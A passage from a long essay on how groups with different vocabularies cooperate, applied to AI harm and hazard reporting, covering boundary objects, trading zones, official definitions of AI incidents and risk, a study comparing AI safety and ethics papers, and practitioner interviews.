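Cooperation also depended on the strict rules Grinnell imposed on anyone who collected for him. Collectors had to number everything from one expedition in a single series, record the altitude and county of each capture, and write full, carefully punctuated notes even when the information seemed to have little value. They could follow these rules without knowing any evolutionary theory, because the rules covered how to collect but not why. Star and Griesemer call the methods a "lingua franca" between amateurs and professionals.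 So the best-known case of cooperation without a common language did have a small one, limited to handling animal specimens.

The groups also did not negotiate the protocol as equals. Alexander paid the salaries and approved the expeditions, and collectors who wanted money or scientific recognition had to meet Grinnell's standards. Star and Griesemer believe that protocols are sure to fail if they merely impose one group's vision on the rest. But they admit that their account has a managerial bias, since the university kept the director's and sponsor's papers in its central archives while the collectors' records are scattered. Any collectors who quit over the rules would probably have left little trace.

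On this account, the city's log would work if an entry took a few minutes, needed no theory and gave each group something it wanted. The engineers might get cleaner data, and the residents a dated record to show the council. The two groups could still disagree about whether the patrols in North were a feedback error or an insult. The log would fail if a resident had to pick the correct type of unsafe control action before the form accepted her complaint, or if she never got anything useful in return.

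Star later thought people had misused the idea. In her 2010 essay, which appeared in French as *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, she objected that much of the later work focused on how flexibly groups can interpret an object and neglected how they move between its loose common form and its precise local ones. She added that boundary objects are not useful at every scale. Samuel Moore quotes a passage from the essay in which she observes that administrators and regulators often try, over time, to standardise an object and make its loose and precise forms equivalent. In the city, a clerk might do this by replacing the box for "what happened" with a menu of eight codes, because codes are easier to count.

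### What the radar engineers traded

In *Trading Zone*, a chapter drawn from his 1997 book *Image and Logic*, the historian Galison started from a puzzle about how physicists cooperate. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers have their own conferences and journals, and they often disagree about what exists and what counts as evidence for it. Some influential philosophical accounts imply that groups this different should fail to understand one another, yet physicists manage to work together.

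Galison drew a comparison from anthropologists' studies of trade. In the Cauca Valley in Colombia, peasants and landowners use the same banknotes every day. The landowners see money as neutral, but some peasants hide a peso note in their hand while a priest christens a baby, believing that the note is baptized instead of the child and will later return to its owner with other notes. The two groups can still trade because they agree on how to exchange money for goods, though they agree on very little else.

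His main case is the Radiation Laboratory, which opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 1940 to develop radar. Physicists there worked beside electrical engineers. Ordinary circuit theory didn't work for microwaves, because they are about as long as the components of a circuit and their energy radiates away. The theorist Julian Schwinger could describe the waves with Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, but engineers couldn't design equipment that way. He gradually adopted one of their methods, the equivalent circuit. An engineer using it replaces a complicated part with a simple imaginary circuit that gives the same output for the same input, and ignores what happens inside the part.

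Galison calls this kind of local meeting ground a trading zone, and compares the hybrid that developed there to a pidgin, a simplified language that groups create to trade with each other. A pidgin becomes a creole when people grow up speaking it. Similarly, after the war, students could train in microwave electronics without belonging to either of the older fields.

The idea of a trading zone suggests that users of the city's log would invent their own jargon, perhaps "empty stop" for a stop in which the officer found nothing. An engineer would treat an empty stop as a correction to the training data, and a mother would think of her son standing against a wall, but they could agree on how many there were last month. The shared term would leave out much of what each of them knew. Galison compares this to a textbook on quantum field theory that the physicists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell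 split into one volume of rules and calculations for experimenters and another of proofs for theorists. Experimenters could do without the proofs, but it is less clear that the mother could leave out how her son was treated, which may be what she most wanted to report.

This conflicts with the argument in system safety that accidents often come from mismatched mental models, since Galison expects the mismatches to last and cooperation to continue anyway. Both can be right, depending on whether the mismatch affects the shared task. People can buy and sell eggs while disagreeing about whether a banknote has a godparent, because the sale doesn't depend on it. But the Mars Polar Lander's software was wrong about something that determined its next command. Similarly, people who disagree about the causes of crime may still be able to use the same log, but somebody may get hurt if they disagree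 about whether an entry marked "urgent" means today or this quarter.

Critics have objected that "trade" suggests a voluntary deal between equals. In *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), Galison replies that the physicists had far more prestige than the radio engineers and controlled the radar programme, but the engineers still changed how the physicists worked. After the war, Schwinger used the engineers' habit of ignoring internal details in his most abstract work on electrons and light. Some linguists believe that when unequal groups come into contact, the weaker group often supplies the grammar and the stronger group the vocabulary, and Galison suspects that something similar happened with radar.

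The reply works for radar because each group needed the other, and London was under bombardment. The police department doesn't need the residents of North in that way. Their relationship is closer to one described in Galison's own chapter. The Motu people of what is now Papua New Guinea had a simplified form of their language for trading pots and sea products. When the British established colonial rule, their police, who were often not Motu speakers, adopted the trading language and expanded it for government work, and it became known as Police Motu. Villagers whom the police had arrested brought it home, and its prestige grew because many of them were men of high standing. A common language can therefore spread widely and work well even when one side has the power to arrest the other.

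In *Trading Plans*, Galison (2013) welcomed the use of his idea in studies of city planning, including disputes over parking spaces in Naples and building in a wooden village in Tampere, Finland. Those disputes are more like an argument about patrols than the radar example is.

### Reworking a list of harms in local terms

The concepts of boundary objects and trading zones describe how groups cooperate when nobody has given them a shared vocabulary. AI companies and regulators usually start with one, a general list of harms such as discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (Kennedy and Vargas Campos, 2024) considers what should happen when such a list is used in a particular school or hospital.

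In the usual practice, which they call translation, specialists match each general term to a local one, and the people in the school receive the result as settled doctrine. They think this is not enough because a school has its own norms, so the same error does different damage there. For example, pupils put up with more surveillance from teachers than they would from strangers, and a teacher may legitimately take away a phone. They propose vernacularisation instead, which a community has to do for itself. The term comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who used it for the way communities take up human rights principles and rework them to make sense locally.

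Kennedy and Vargas Campos demonstrate the idea with education. They first identify four distinctive features of education: its particular view of privacy, the authority of teaching, the social nature of learning, and the aim of changing pupils and society instead of reproducing them. They then take misinformation from a general list, which defines it as false or low-quality information that gives people false beliefs, and ask how it would affect each feature. In education, misinformation becomes "Accuracy, Authenticity and Treatment Harms", which include weaker relationships between pupils and teachers, less trust in teaching, and lost opportunities for pupils to develop.

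Finally, they trace these harms through three levels. At the level of the software, pupils do badly because they lack knowledge or because the program marks their work wrongly. At the level of its use, pupils build up "learning debt", fail classes and face punishment at home. At the level of society, trust in teachers declines and young people leave school badly prepared for work.

The exercise does add something. Someone using only the general list would probably test how often a tutoring program makes false statements. The reworked list also gives a school reason to suspect the software when marks fall, and it shows who is likely to be blamed. Kennedy and Vargas Campos expect that to be the teachers, whom they call a "moral crumple zone" because they would absorb the blame for a badly designed system.

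But no teachers or pupils took part. The four features come from academic writing on education, and the two authors worked out the rest themselves, describing it as one plausible result. By their own definition, this is closer to translation by specialists than to vernacularisation. One of the harms, for example, is that "trust in formative ideology (pedagogy) is degraded", which is wording a parent would be unlikely to use. In their section on limitations, they also give much of the work to AI developers, who would need trained researchers with access to the community. They recognise that communities with bad experiences of research may refuse.

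In the city's log, the same process would replace the general heading "discrimination" with whatever North's residents call it. It would probably also add entries that no general list contains, such as parents keeping their sons indoors on evenings when patrols are heaviest. This would cause trouble when South, or another city, did the same and came up with different headings. Kennedy and Vargas Campos like that the method suits education, where safety policies can differ from school to school. They don't explain how anyone would compare two schools, although they want to keep the general lists for purposes such as framing law.

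### One word for several kinds of fairness

A word that everyone already uses may mislead more than separate local vocabularies, which at least look different from one another. "Fairness" is a well-documented example in computing, and Deirdre Mulligan, Joshua Kroll and colleagues examined it in *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019). Lawyers tend to think of fairness as protection from discrimination and mistreatment. Social scientists look at power and institutions, while computer scientists define it as a mathematical condition, such as equal error rates.

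Their example is the scores that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such score, COMPAS, was unfair to Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were far more likely to have been labelled high-risk than white defendants who did not reoffend. The company that made COMPAS replied that the score was fair, because a given rating meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

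A hypothetical example shows how both sides could have calculated correctly. Two groups have 100 defendants each. In the first group, 50 people reoffend, and the program labels 50 people high-risk, of whom 40 reoffend. In the second, 20 people reoffend, and the program labels 20 people high-risk, of whom 16 reoffend. In both groups, 80 per cent of the people labelled high-risk reoffend, so the program is fair by the company's test. But among people who don't reoffend, the program labels 10 out of 50 high-risk in the first group (20 per cent) and only 4 out of 80 in the second (5 per cent), so it is unfair by ProPublica's test.

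A lawyer would ask whether a defendant can challenge the label. A sociologist might doubt the figure of 50, since police find more offences where they patrol more.

Mulligan and colleagues propose a structured set of questions to break down what each speaker means by fairness, rather than choosing one correct meaning. The questions are meant to help a team find its real disagreements and cooperate where it has no consensus. This approach partly supports both views, because the team gains a shared vocabulary, but one for describing how its members differ.

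The Toolbox Dialogue method, which philosophers and scientists began to develop at the University of Idaho in the 2000s, applies a similar approach to research teams. Each member rates their agreement with a series of statements about research, for instance about whether it must start from a hypothesis. The team then discusses the statements and usually rates them again.

The difference between the two sets of ratings is hard to interpret as a measure of the method's effect. Two people's scores may move apart because they have understood each other for the first time, and converging scores don't show that the team will later find a hazard it would otherwise have missed. The statements would also need rewriting for a group that included the residents of North, who may have no opinion about hypotheses. The statement "A stop that finds nothing does no harm" would probably start a better conversation,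 particularly if the commander had to rate it too.

### Which words have to stay fixed

The historical cases are weaker evidence than they first seem. The museum and the radar laboratory both succeeded, and neither study examines a similar enterprise with the same mix of groups that failed. Neither case included people who, like the residents, were affected by what the others were building. But the cases undermine the idea that people must agree on concepts before they can work together, and they suggest where agreement matters.

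Galison describes a trading zone that consisted of a single number. Around 1990 mathematicians and string theorists, who understood almost nothing of each other's methods, both counted the curves of a certain type on a surface. The physicists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians 2,682,549,425. The mathematicians then found a mistake in their computer program, and after correcting it they got the physicists' number. They could discover the mistake only because both groups were counting the same thing; if each had meant something different by "curve", they could have kept both answers and never found it.

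Hazard logs can have the same problem. If one city counts a stop as wrongful only when a court has ruled against it, and another counts every stop that finds nothing, the second city can look far worse even if its officers behave better. Comparing cities or years requires a consistent definition, and so does showing that a fix has worked.

Enforcement also requires words with fixed meanings, though not necessarily the words that safety specialists worry about. An ombudsman could hold the welfare office to the rule that it must speak to a claimant before stopping her payment, whatever he thinks a hazard is. But he needs to know whether a recorded message counts as speaking to her, because the city may well decide that it does. Terms like "hazard" need the same precision once a law or contract attaches a duty to them, such as reporting every hazard within three days.

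Finding out what is going wrong, by contrast, doesn't require common concepts. A log that accepts only the types of trouble its designers anticipated will miss the rest, and a rule that every entry must name a hazard in Leveson's sense would exclude most of what residents know. Choosing a repair doesn't require common concepts either. The commander might cut the evening patrols in North because they waste fuel, and the residents might want the cut because they are tired of being treated as suspects.

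Setting priorities is a difficult case for this argument. Engineers and residents can each rank the hazards by their own idea of severity, and the two lists may be more informative than an average. But a department that can afford only one repair this year has to choose from a single list. A common definition of "severe" would not settle the disagreement, because the groups would have the same dispute when writing the definition.

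This suggests a log with an open box for residents' own words, which nobody may edit, and a few strictly defined fields beside it, such as the date, the place, the person responsible and the deadline. Somebody would have to connect the two by reading the open boxes and noticing when several people had described the same thing in different ways. Star and Griesemer observe that reconciling meanings takes substantial labour from everyone involved. The engineers and the clerk would do this work as part of their paid jobs, while the residents would do it unpaid in their evenings.

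The field for closing an entry is the most likely to cause trouble. The department may count an entry as closed once it has sent a reply, whereas the resident who wrote it will count it as closed only when the stops end. Under the department's definition, the log could show every hazard in North as dealt with while the patrols continue unchanged. Grinnell could settle such matters himself, because he ran the museum and the collectors wanted his approval. In the city, whoever runs the log would probably define "closed", unless the council gives the residents a vote on it.

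## What definitions, glossaries and publications show

Governments and standards bodies have tried to define some of the terms that a hazard log needs. The most deliberate attempt for AI came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that also monitors AI incidents through public sources. Its experts and government delegates debated the wording for more than 18 months, using a comparison of over 30 frameworks, standards and laws. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, regulators in different countries need common terms to work together on risks and hazards. Sean McGregor, who helped to build the AI Incident Database and is a director of the Digital Safety Research Institute, advised on the definitions. He called a shared definition the start of developing safer AI together.

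### Four official vocabularies

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The harms fall into four groups: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws that protect certain rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The notes under the definitions widen these groups a good deal by including mental health under health, money under property, and a person's reputation under rights. A community can be people who share an activity, so the four-weekly workers in the invented welfare office would count as one.

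The paper's acknowledgements list companies, ministries, universities, trade unions and civil society groups. Affected people seem to have been represented only by indirect stakeholders.

Engineers who write product standards have an older text, *Safety aspects* (2014), which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish as Guide 51. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", close to the broad definition that Leveson rejected. But it defines harm narrowly, as injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A breach of someone's rights doesn't count unless it also causes one of these.

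The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is revising its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework's opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk but doesn't use the word "hazard". The EU's AI Act is law, and the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the Act's 68 definitions.

| | Harm | Hazard | Risk | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, Guide 51 | Injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment | A potential source of harm | How probable a harm is, combined with its severity | No definition, but a "hazardous event" is one that can cause harm |
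| Perset and Aranda, for the OECD | Both actual harm and the risk of it | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | A function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences | An event or circumstance that leads to a listed harm |
| NIST, opening chapter | A negative impact on people, organisations, society, the environment or the planet | No definition | An event's probability combined with the size of its consequences, good or bad | No definition |
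| European Commission, AI Act | No definition | No definition | How probable a harm is, combined with its severity | Only "serious incident" |

The four agree most closely on risk, and the AI Act's definition is almost word for word the one in Guide 51. But the Act omits a note that matters to the welfare claimant. In Guide 51, the probability of harm includes people's chances of avoiding or limiting it, so a telephone that nobody answers makes the risk greater. The Act also doesn't define "harm", though its definition of risk uses the word. Borrowing Guide 51's definition of harm would exclude the breaches of fundamental rights that the Act elsewhere treats as serious. The consolidated text in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* confirms that the EU's amendments of July 2026 did not change the definition of risk.

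NIST adapted its definition of risk from a different ISO standard, ISO 31000, in which consequences can be good as well as bad. An office could therefore include the money it saves by refusing claims quickly in the same calculation as the wrongful refusals. NIST then gives a narrower formula for negative impacts, which is much like the other three.

A larger difference is who decides how much risk is acceptable. Guide 51 bases tolerable risk on "the current values of society". NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives. This definition makes sense for a company risking its own money. In the welfare office, however, claimants would bear most of the risk of wrongful refusals, while the office decided how many to tolerate. NIST acknowledges that a system can harm people who don't use it, and that communities can influence risk tolerance.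 But where no guidelines exist, it leaves the organisation to define a reasonable level.

Article 3 of the AI Act separately defines the company that provides a system, the organisation that uses it, the importer and the distributor, but it does not define "affected persons". The definition of AI literacy includes them among the people who should understand AI well enough to be aware of its possible harms.

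### A false mark that somebody catches

Suppose the city's program marks a family's claim as fraudulent, but a caseworker notices the four-weekly wages and clears the mark two days before the payment is due. The family gets its money on time. The city may or may not consider this worth recording, depending on which vocabulary it uses.

Under the OECD's definitions, such near misses are hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents in its working definition, and notes that no consensus on the meaning of "incident" had emerged by July 2025.

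| Vocabulary | What the event is | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, Guide 51 | A hazardous event, if stopping the payment could have damaged the family's health or property | A ruling that a missed benefit payment is neither kind of damage, which would put the event outside the definitions |
| Perset and Aranda, for the OECD | An AI hazard | Evidence that the false mark broke the law or harmed somebody's mental health, which would make it an AI incident |
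| NIST, opening chapter | An event with small consequences and no special name | A judgement that the mark was itself a negative impact, for example on civil liberties |
| European Commission, AI Act | An event with no special name | A finding that the mark infringed EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which would make it a serious incident |
| *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* | An incident | Evidence that no harm could have followed |
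| System safety | A hazard that ended without a loss | Evidence that somebody with authority to clear the mark knew of the mistake from the start |

Each year, the program in the invented city wrongly marks 1,000 workers who are paid every four weeks. If caseworkers catch 900 of these mistakes in time, a register based on the OECD's definitions would contain 100 incidents and 900 hazards, while a register that counts near misses as incidents would contain 1,000 incidents. As with wrongful stops, the choice of definition alone would make one city look ten times as dangerous as another.

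Under the AI Act, the total could be anywhere from zero to 1,000. If a court decided that marking people for the rhythm of their wages was unlawful discrimination, every mark might infringe an obligation that protects fundamental rights. The Act doesn't require such an infringement to be serious. Perset and Aranda describe their definition of a serious incident as aligned with the Act's, but theirs requires a "serious" violation of human rights or a "serious" breach of the law. A minor infringement would therefore be a serious incident under the Act but only an ordinary incident under the OECD definition.

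This matters because Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. In the city, the provider is the software company, but the caseworker who catches the mistakes works for the benefits office. The company may not know about the 900 unless the office tells it.

The OECD leaves each government to decide which incidents are serious and which hazards to cover. Its definitions therefore work rather like Star and Griesemer's boundary objects, which are loose in common use and precise only in local use. This flexibility probably made it easier for so many governments to approve one paper, but it makes their later counts harder to compare. Further work may make the counts more comparable. The OECD later published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025), and the European Commission sought alignment with the OECD's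 framework in its draft guidance on reporting serious incidents.

### Lists that mix risks with harms

Official definitions help only if people use them. In an opinion piece, Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, complain that companies and academics regularly confuse the two terms. Pownall founded AIAAIC, which documents harms from AI and automation, and the piece draws on its study of selected published taxonomies. They give four examples:

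- A Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm.
- A 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell lists security breaches as a harm, beside monetary loss and damage to reputation.
- A Google DeepMind paper on large language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably.
- The International AI Safety Report cites AIAAIC's own taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards.

The Microsoft example is the clearest. A missing fail-safe does not itself hurt anyone. In system safety it would be a possible cause of a hazard, like the biased model in the police example. A company that classified it as a harm might never ask who had been hurt.

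The security breach is more debatable. Pownall and Kanayama consider it not inherently harmful, but under the OECD's definitions a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights is itself a harm. If attackers copied people's medical files and the hospital had broken data protection law, there would be a harm under the OECD's definitions before anybody had misused the files. Critch and Russell's list therefore looks reasonable under those definitions, although it looks careless under the ones in Guide 51.

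Pownall and Kanayama make their own mistake by defining risks as negative impacts that "will occur". In all four official texts, a risk is partly a matter of probability, and many risks never lead to harm. They add that a hazard usually means a form of future threat, but under Guide 51 an unguarded saw is already a hazard, even if nobody ever touches it.

The confusion also appears in official texts. In an annex, Perset and Aranda call harm an "umbrella concept" that covers both the risk of harm and harm that has happened. The annex also gives a severity scale that rises from "hazard" through "incident" to "catastrophe", as if a hazard were a very mild harm. Yet the main text includes serious hazards that could plausibly lead to a disaster, and these are more worrying than a small incident that has already happened.

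Pownall and Kanayama blame the confusion on several things, including the lack of standard definitions and the media's preference for stories about human extinction. Most seriously, they charge that companies prefer to talk about risk because it diverts attention from damage they have already done. They offer no example of a company that escaped blame this way, but it could happen. The welfare office, for instance, could accurately enter "risk of wrongful refusal: medium" in its annual report for a year in which 100 families lost their payments, and readers would not learn about those families.

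They want lawmakers to keep risks and harms apart and to hold businesses accountable for present harms. The separation seems sound for a log, which could have one field for what happened to somebody and another for what might happen next. Both fields deserve to be taken seriously. The 900 marks that caseworkers caught harmed few people, or none, but they have the same cause as the 100 that got through. The office could learn from the caught marks without anybody missing the rent.

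### A glossary for aid workers and technologists

Another remedy is to keep both meanings and warn people about them. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI glossary* has plain-language definitions for humanitarian organisations and the technologists who build AI tools for them, and readers need no technical background. According to its introduction, a humanitarian may think of a prototype or a new innovation when a data scientist mentions a "model", and a data scientist may think of cybersecurity when a humanitarian mentions "protection". For aid workers, protection generally means keeping people safe from violence, coercion and abuse.

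An agency that runs a refugee camp might ask a software company whether its registration tool has protection built in. The company says yes, because the tool encrypts the data. The agency concludes that the tool won't expose anybody to reprisals, and signs the contract. Nobody has lied, and neither side sees a reason to ask more, because "protection" is a familiar word to both. A glossary might quickly reveal that they mean different things by it, if somebody thought to look it up.

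CDAC Network's approach resembles the questions that Mulligan and colleagues proposed for "fairness", since both aim to find where two people mean different things. It takes little effort, and a team could use it at its first meeting. It also avoids giving "protection" one official meaning, which would force one of the two professions to unlearn its own. NIST comes closer to setting official meanings in *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, a central glossary. NIST planned to add terms for generative AI to it, according to a copy of its guidance in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*.

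The glossary's introduction mentions harm to communities as a possible result of misunderstanding, but it is written for the organisations. A refugee who fears that the government she fled could get her address has no specialist term to look up, and the agency and the company could agree completely on what protection means without knowing about her fear. The introduction also reports no trial of whether projects that use the glossary go better than projects that don't.

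### The vocabulary of 3,550 research papers

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics often study the same systems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) set out to measure how much the two groups' writing differs.

They gathered 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, up to July 2025. The ethics papers are the proceedings since 2018 of the field's two largest conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from individual researchers and from 35 laboratories and research groups, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They left out blog posts, where much discussion of AI safety takes place, and safety papers about a single application, such as electricity grids.

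The two collection methods affect what the comparison can show. A conference accepts papers on many subjects from whoever submits them, while a laboratory's website lists what its own staff work on. Excluding applications also removed the safety papers whose researchers were most likely to have met the people who run a particular system. For example, a hazard analysis of one hospital's software might well have been excluded.

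Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the distinctive words by comparing how often each word occurs in the two collections. With invented figures, for example, if "recourse" made up 30 of every 100,000 words in the ethics papers and 1 of every 100,000 in the safety papers, the ratio would be 30 and the word's score, the natural logarithm of that ratio, would be about 3.4. A word equally common in both would score 0, and a word more common in the safety papers would have a negative score. They used a more elaborate version that adjusts for rare words, whose ratios can be large by chance.

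| | Mostly in the ethics papers | Mostly in the safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong | Disparity, injustice, lack of recourse, facial recognition | Catastrophic risks, technical bugs, backdoor attacks, unfamiliar inputs |
| What to do about it | Participatory methods, equitable decisions, institutional transparency | Analysis of a model's internal workings, monitoring of its written reasoning, machine unlearning |

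The most relevant difference for a shared language is in the use of participatory methods, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find frequently in AI ethics and almost never in AI safety. By this measure, the researchers who work most closely on the behaviour of advanced models seldom describe their methods as involving the people those models affect.

However, word counts can exaggerate such differences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned it to categories of risk and remedy. They found that some papers in both fields gather safety requirements from stakeholders. A safety researcher who interviews hospital staff may call this "requirements elicitation" and never write "participatory". Machine unlearning, which removes the influence of some training data from a model, is among the distinctive safety terms, but both fields use it to protect privacy.

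The reading turned up seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including poor benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use of AI and lack of explanation. But the two fields want explanations for different purposes. Ethics research mainly wants them to help people hold somebody accountable after a system has failed, while safety research mainly wants them to help developers prevent the failure. For the welfare program, the ethics researcher would want a letter telling the claimant why the office refused her and how to appeal. The safety researcher would want to look inside the program before the city switched it on. If the city promised "explanations", it could provide one of these without the other.

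The categories have the same terminology problem that Pownall and Kanayama described. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their main ethics categories from a taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. They present all six as types of risk, but three have "harms" in their names, such as "misinformation harms", and a fourth is "information hazards".

A single author categorized all the papers in random order, which guards against some kinds of drift. But without a second reader, there is no measure of how often two people would disagree about a paper. Titles and abstracts are also a poor guide to participation. Researchers may consult a dozen claimants and mention it only in the methods section, or put "participatory" in the title after one workshop.

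### Whether the two fields are converging

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two bodies of work have become more alike. They used a language model called SentenceBERT to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each year, they calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of lists, one from each field. This score is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. The average score rose over the years. Comparing each paper with the average paper of the other field showed that the safety papers were moving towards ethics, rather than the reverse.

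They warn that AI writing tools may have made scientific prose more uniform, which would raise the score without the two fields understanding each other any better. The score may also have risen because both fields now write a great deal about the same large language models, which would make their abstracts more alike even if the researchers never read one another's work. SentenceBERT would probably place two abstracts about explanations close together even if one meant appeal letters and the other meant the inner workings of a neural network.

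Citations would be a better test, since a safety researcher who cites an ethics paper presumably knows about it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't count citations. They warn that researchers rediscover each other's ideas without citing them. Similar abstracts can't rule this out and could even be a sign of it.

They also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into AI safety and is the work most likely to connect the fields. They excluded it as a separate category because they found it unclear what the term covers. Dobbe's argument falls in much the same area. A study designed to compare two camps tends to find a divide between them.

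### Four ways of handling the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the two communities deal with their differences. In radical confrontation, people mainly try to discredit the other side. Some accuse the founders of AI safety of bad motives, and others dismiss ethics research as too minor to matter for humanity's future. Disengagement means refusing to discuss the differences, often by asking everyone to get on with the technical work. In compartmentalised coexistence, people share a conference or a committee but talk past one another. For example, they may agree that one group will handle fairness and the other alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Critical bridging means mapping the disagreements openly while working together where possible.

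The welfare office could easily slip into coexistence. The safety team tests whether the program's comparison is accurate, the ethics team checks whether it treats groups equally, and each writes a good report. Neither report covers the unanswered telephone or the instruction to refuse marked claims. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some problems are missed because they lie where the two fields meet.

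They favour a restricted form of bridging, similar to how Galison's physicists and radio engineers worked together. The fields would work on shared problems, such as unreliable benchmarks, without first settling their moral and political differences. The evidence for this plan is that the problems overlap. They didn't study whether working on an overlapping problem jointly has gone better than working on it separately, and some of the obstacles they list, such as who pays for research, lie outside the papers they counted.

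They also concede that they may underestimate confrontation, since compromise can let a company display its concern for ethics or safety without changing anything. This matters most for affected people, who often can't bridge. A claimants' union might get the instruction withdrawn by taking the benefits office to court, whereas agreeing to look for common ground might get it a seat on a committee.

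### What counts as "safe"

"Safety" is the most contested word, and the two fields and the engineers all want to use it. Guide 51 defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product can still hurt people if society accepts the risk. The guide acknowledges that the public usually takes the word to mean protection from every hazard, and it advises drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add no information. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", and "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering".

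AI developers would have to change many of their terms if they followed this advice. A "safety filter" might become a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons, and a "safe" model might become one that refuses certain requests. The new names would be clumsier, but a school or a benefits office could see that the filter does not address wrongful refusals.

The dispute has sharpened over the term "safety case". In older safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list safety cases among the methods that AI safety papers now propose for assessing AI systems. Safety engineers such as Heidy Khlaaf object that their profession's terms lose their established meanings when AI developers use them.

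A safety case is made for a particular use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. Its developer might instead argue that the model isn't capable enough to help anybody build a biological weapon. That argument could be useful, and writing it down would let outsiders challenge the evidence. But it covers only one kind of misuse, and if the developer calls it a safety case, a hospital might take it as a reason to let the model advise on doses. The name "weapons capability assessment" would be harder to misread.

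AI researchers can fairly reply that no profession owns an ordinary word like "safety", and that engineers haven't agreed on its meaning either. If "the established meaning" is Guide 51's, safety concerns health, property and the environment, and a family whom software falsely accuses of fraud may have no safety complaint. Leveson's definition would cover the accusation if the people who list the losses included it. Ethics researchers, who have written most about recourse, would be unlikely to welcome a return to the narrower meaning.

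A traditional safety case for the welfare program would at least force the city to state how many wrongful refusals it considers tolerable. Guide 51 would have the city consult the current values of society, but the guide's clause on tolerable risk doesn't explain how to find out what these are. The city might take them from its budget or a survey of taxpayers, and either way the figure would go into the safety case before any claimant had seen it.

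## What practitioners say in interviews

The software company would probably write much of the city's safety case, so how people at such companies talk about harm affects what goes into it. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All of them assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning systems. Most worked for large multinationals and lived in North America.

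Eleven interviewees were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers such as ethics reviewers, eight were managers and two were engineers. Some of the researchers had technical training, but much of what the study reports about engineers comes from people who work alongside them. The research team, which included four people with posts at Google Research, found participants through its own networks and asked each one to suggest others. The sample therefore probably leans towards people who already cared about the subject.

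### Harm, failure and loose definitions

The practitioners said that their field has no accepted definition of social and ethical risk. Most thought of it as harm to users or to society, but they differed about which groups to prioritise. One product manager found that concentrating on users worked well in a company of engineers, while others put historically marginalised communities first. Some looked for breaches of the company's published AI principles, and a few looked for violations of human rights.

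These differences would change which hazards a team finds. At the welfare office the user is the caseworker, so a team that looks for harm to users might test whether the screen confuses her and never consider whether the claimant can pay rent.

One product manager, who has to run the meetings, said that sociologists start from harm, whereas engineers often think in terms of failure. The same split appeared in the case of the October refusal. Rismani and colleagues conclude that the lack of a common language can slow the work and cause frustration. Their evidence is only what participants reported, since nobody compared the speed of teams that did and didn't share definitions.

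Many participants also saw an advantage in loose definitions, particularly for new technologies, because a strict definition might exclude a harm that nobody had foreseen. A team that defined harm in 2015 as unequal error rates, for example, would have had no category for a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to stay up all night talking to it. But some engineers felt ill-equipped to define risks and wanted formal guidelines. A company could satisfy both groups by setting definitions for each product and letting anyone add to the list.

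Professional background also affected the choice of remedy. Engineers tended to propose new training data, adjustments to the model, or filters on inputs and outputs. Ethicists, social scientists and designers preferred changes to the interface, company policy or user education. All accepted that a system may need several remedies, and one computer scientist described handing a problem to colleagues when no algorithm could solve it. Specialists can hand over problems in this way without sharing a vocabulary, as long as they recognise the limits of their own expertise.

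### First impressions of FMEA and STPA

The second half of each interview dealt with FMEA and STPA. The interviewer explained FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with the example of a new surgical technique, taking about five minutes for each. She discussed each method with the participant for about ten minutes, and alternated the order of the two between interviews. None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering, and none carried out an analysis.

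Practitioners liked the structure of both methods. A research scientist said that nobody had formalised the definition of failure modes for machine learning very well until now. Several noticed that FMEA resembled the brainstorming they already did, but with the steps in order. They could easily think of failures, such as a chatbot that gives worse answers to people from poorer postcodes.

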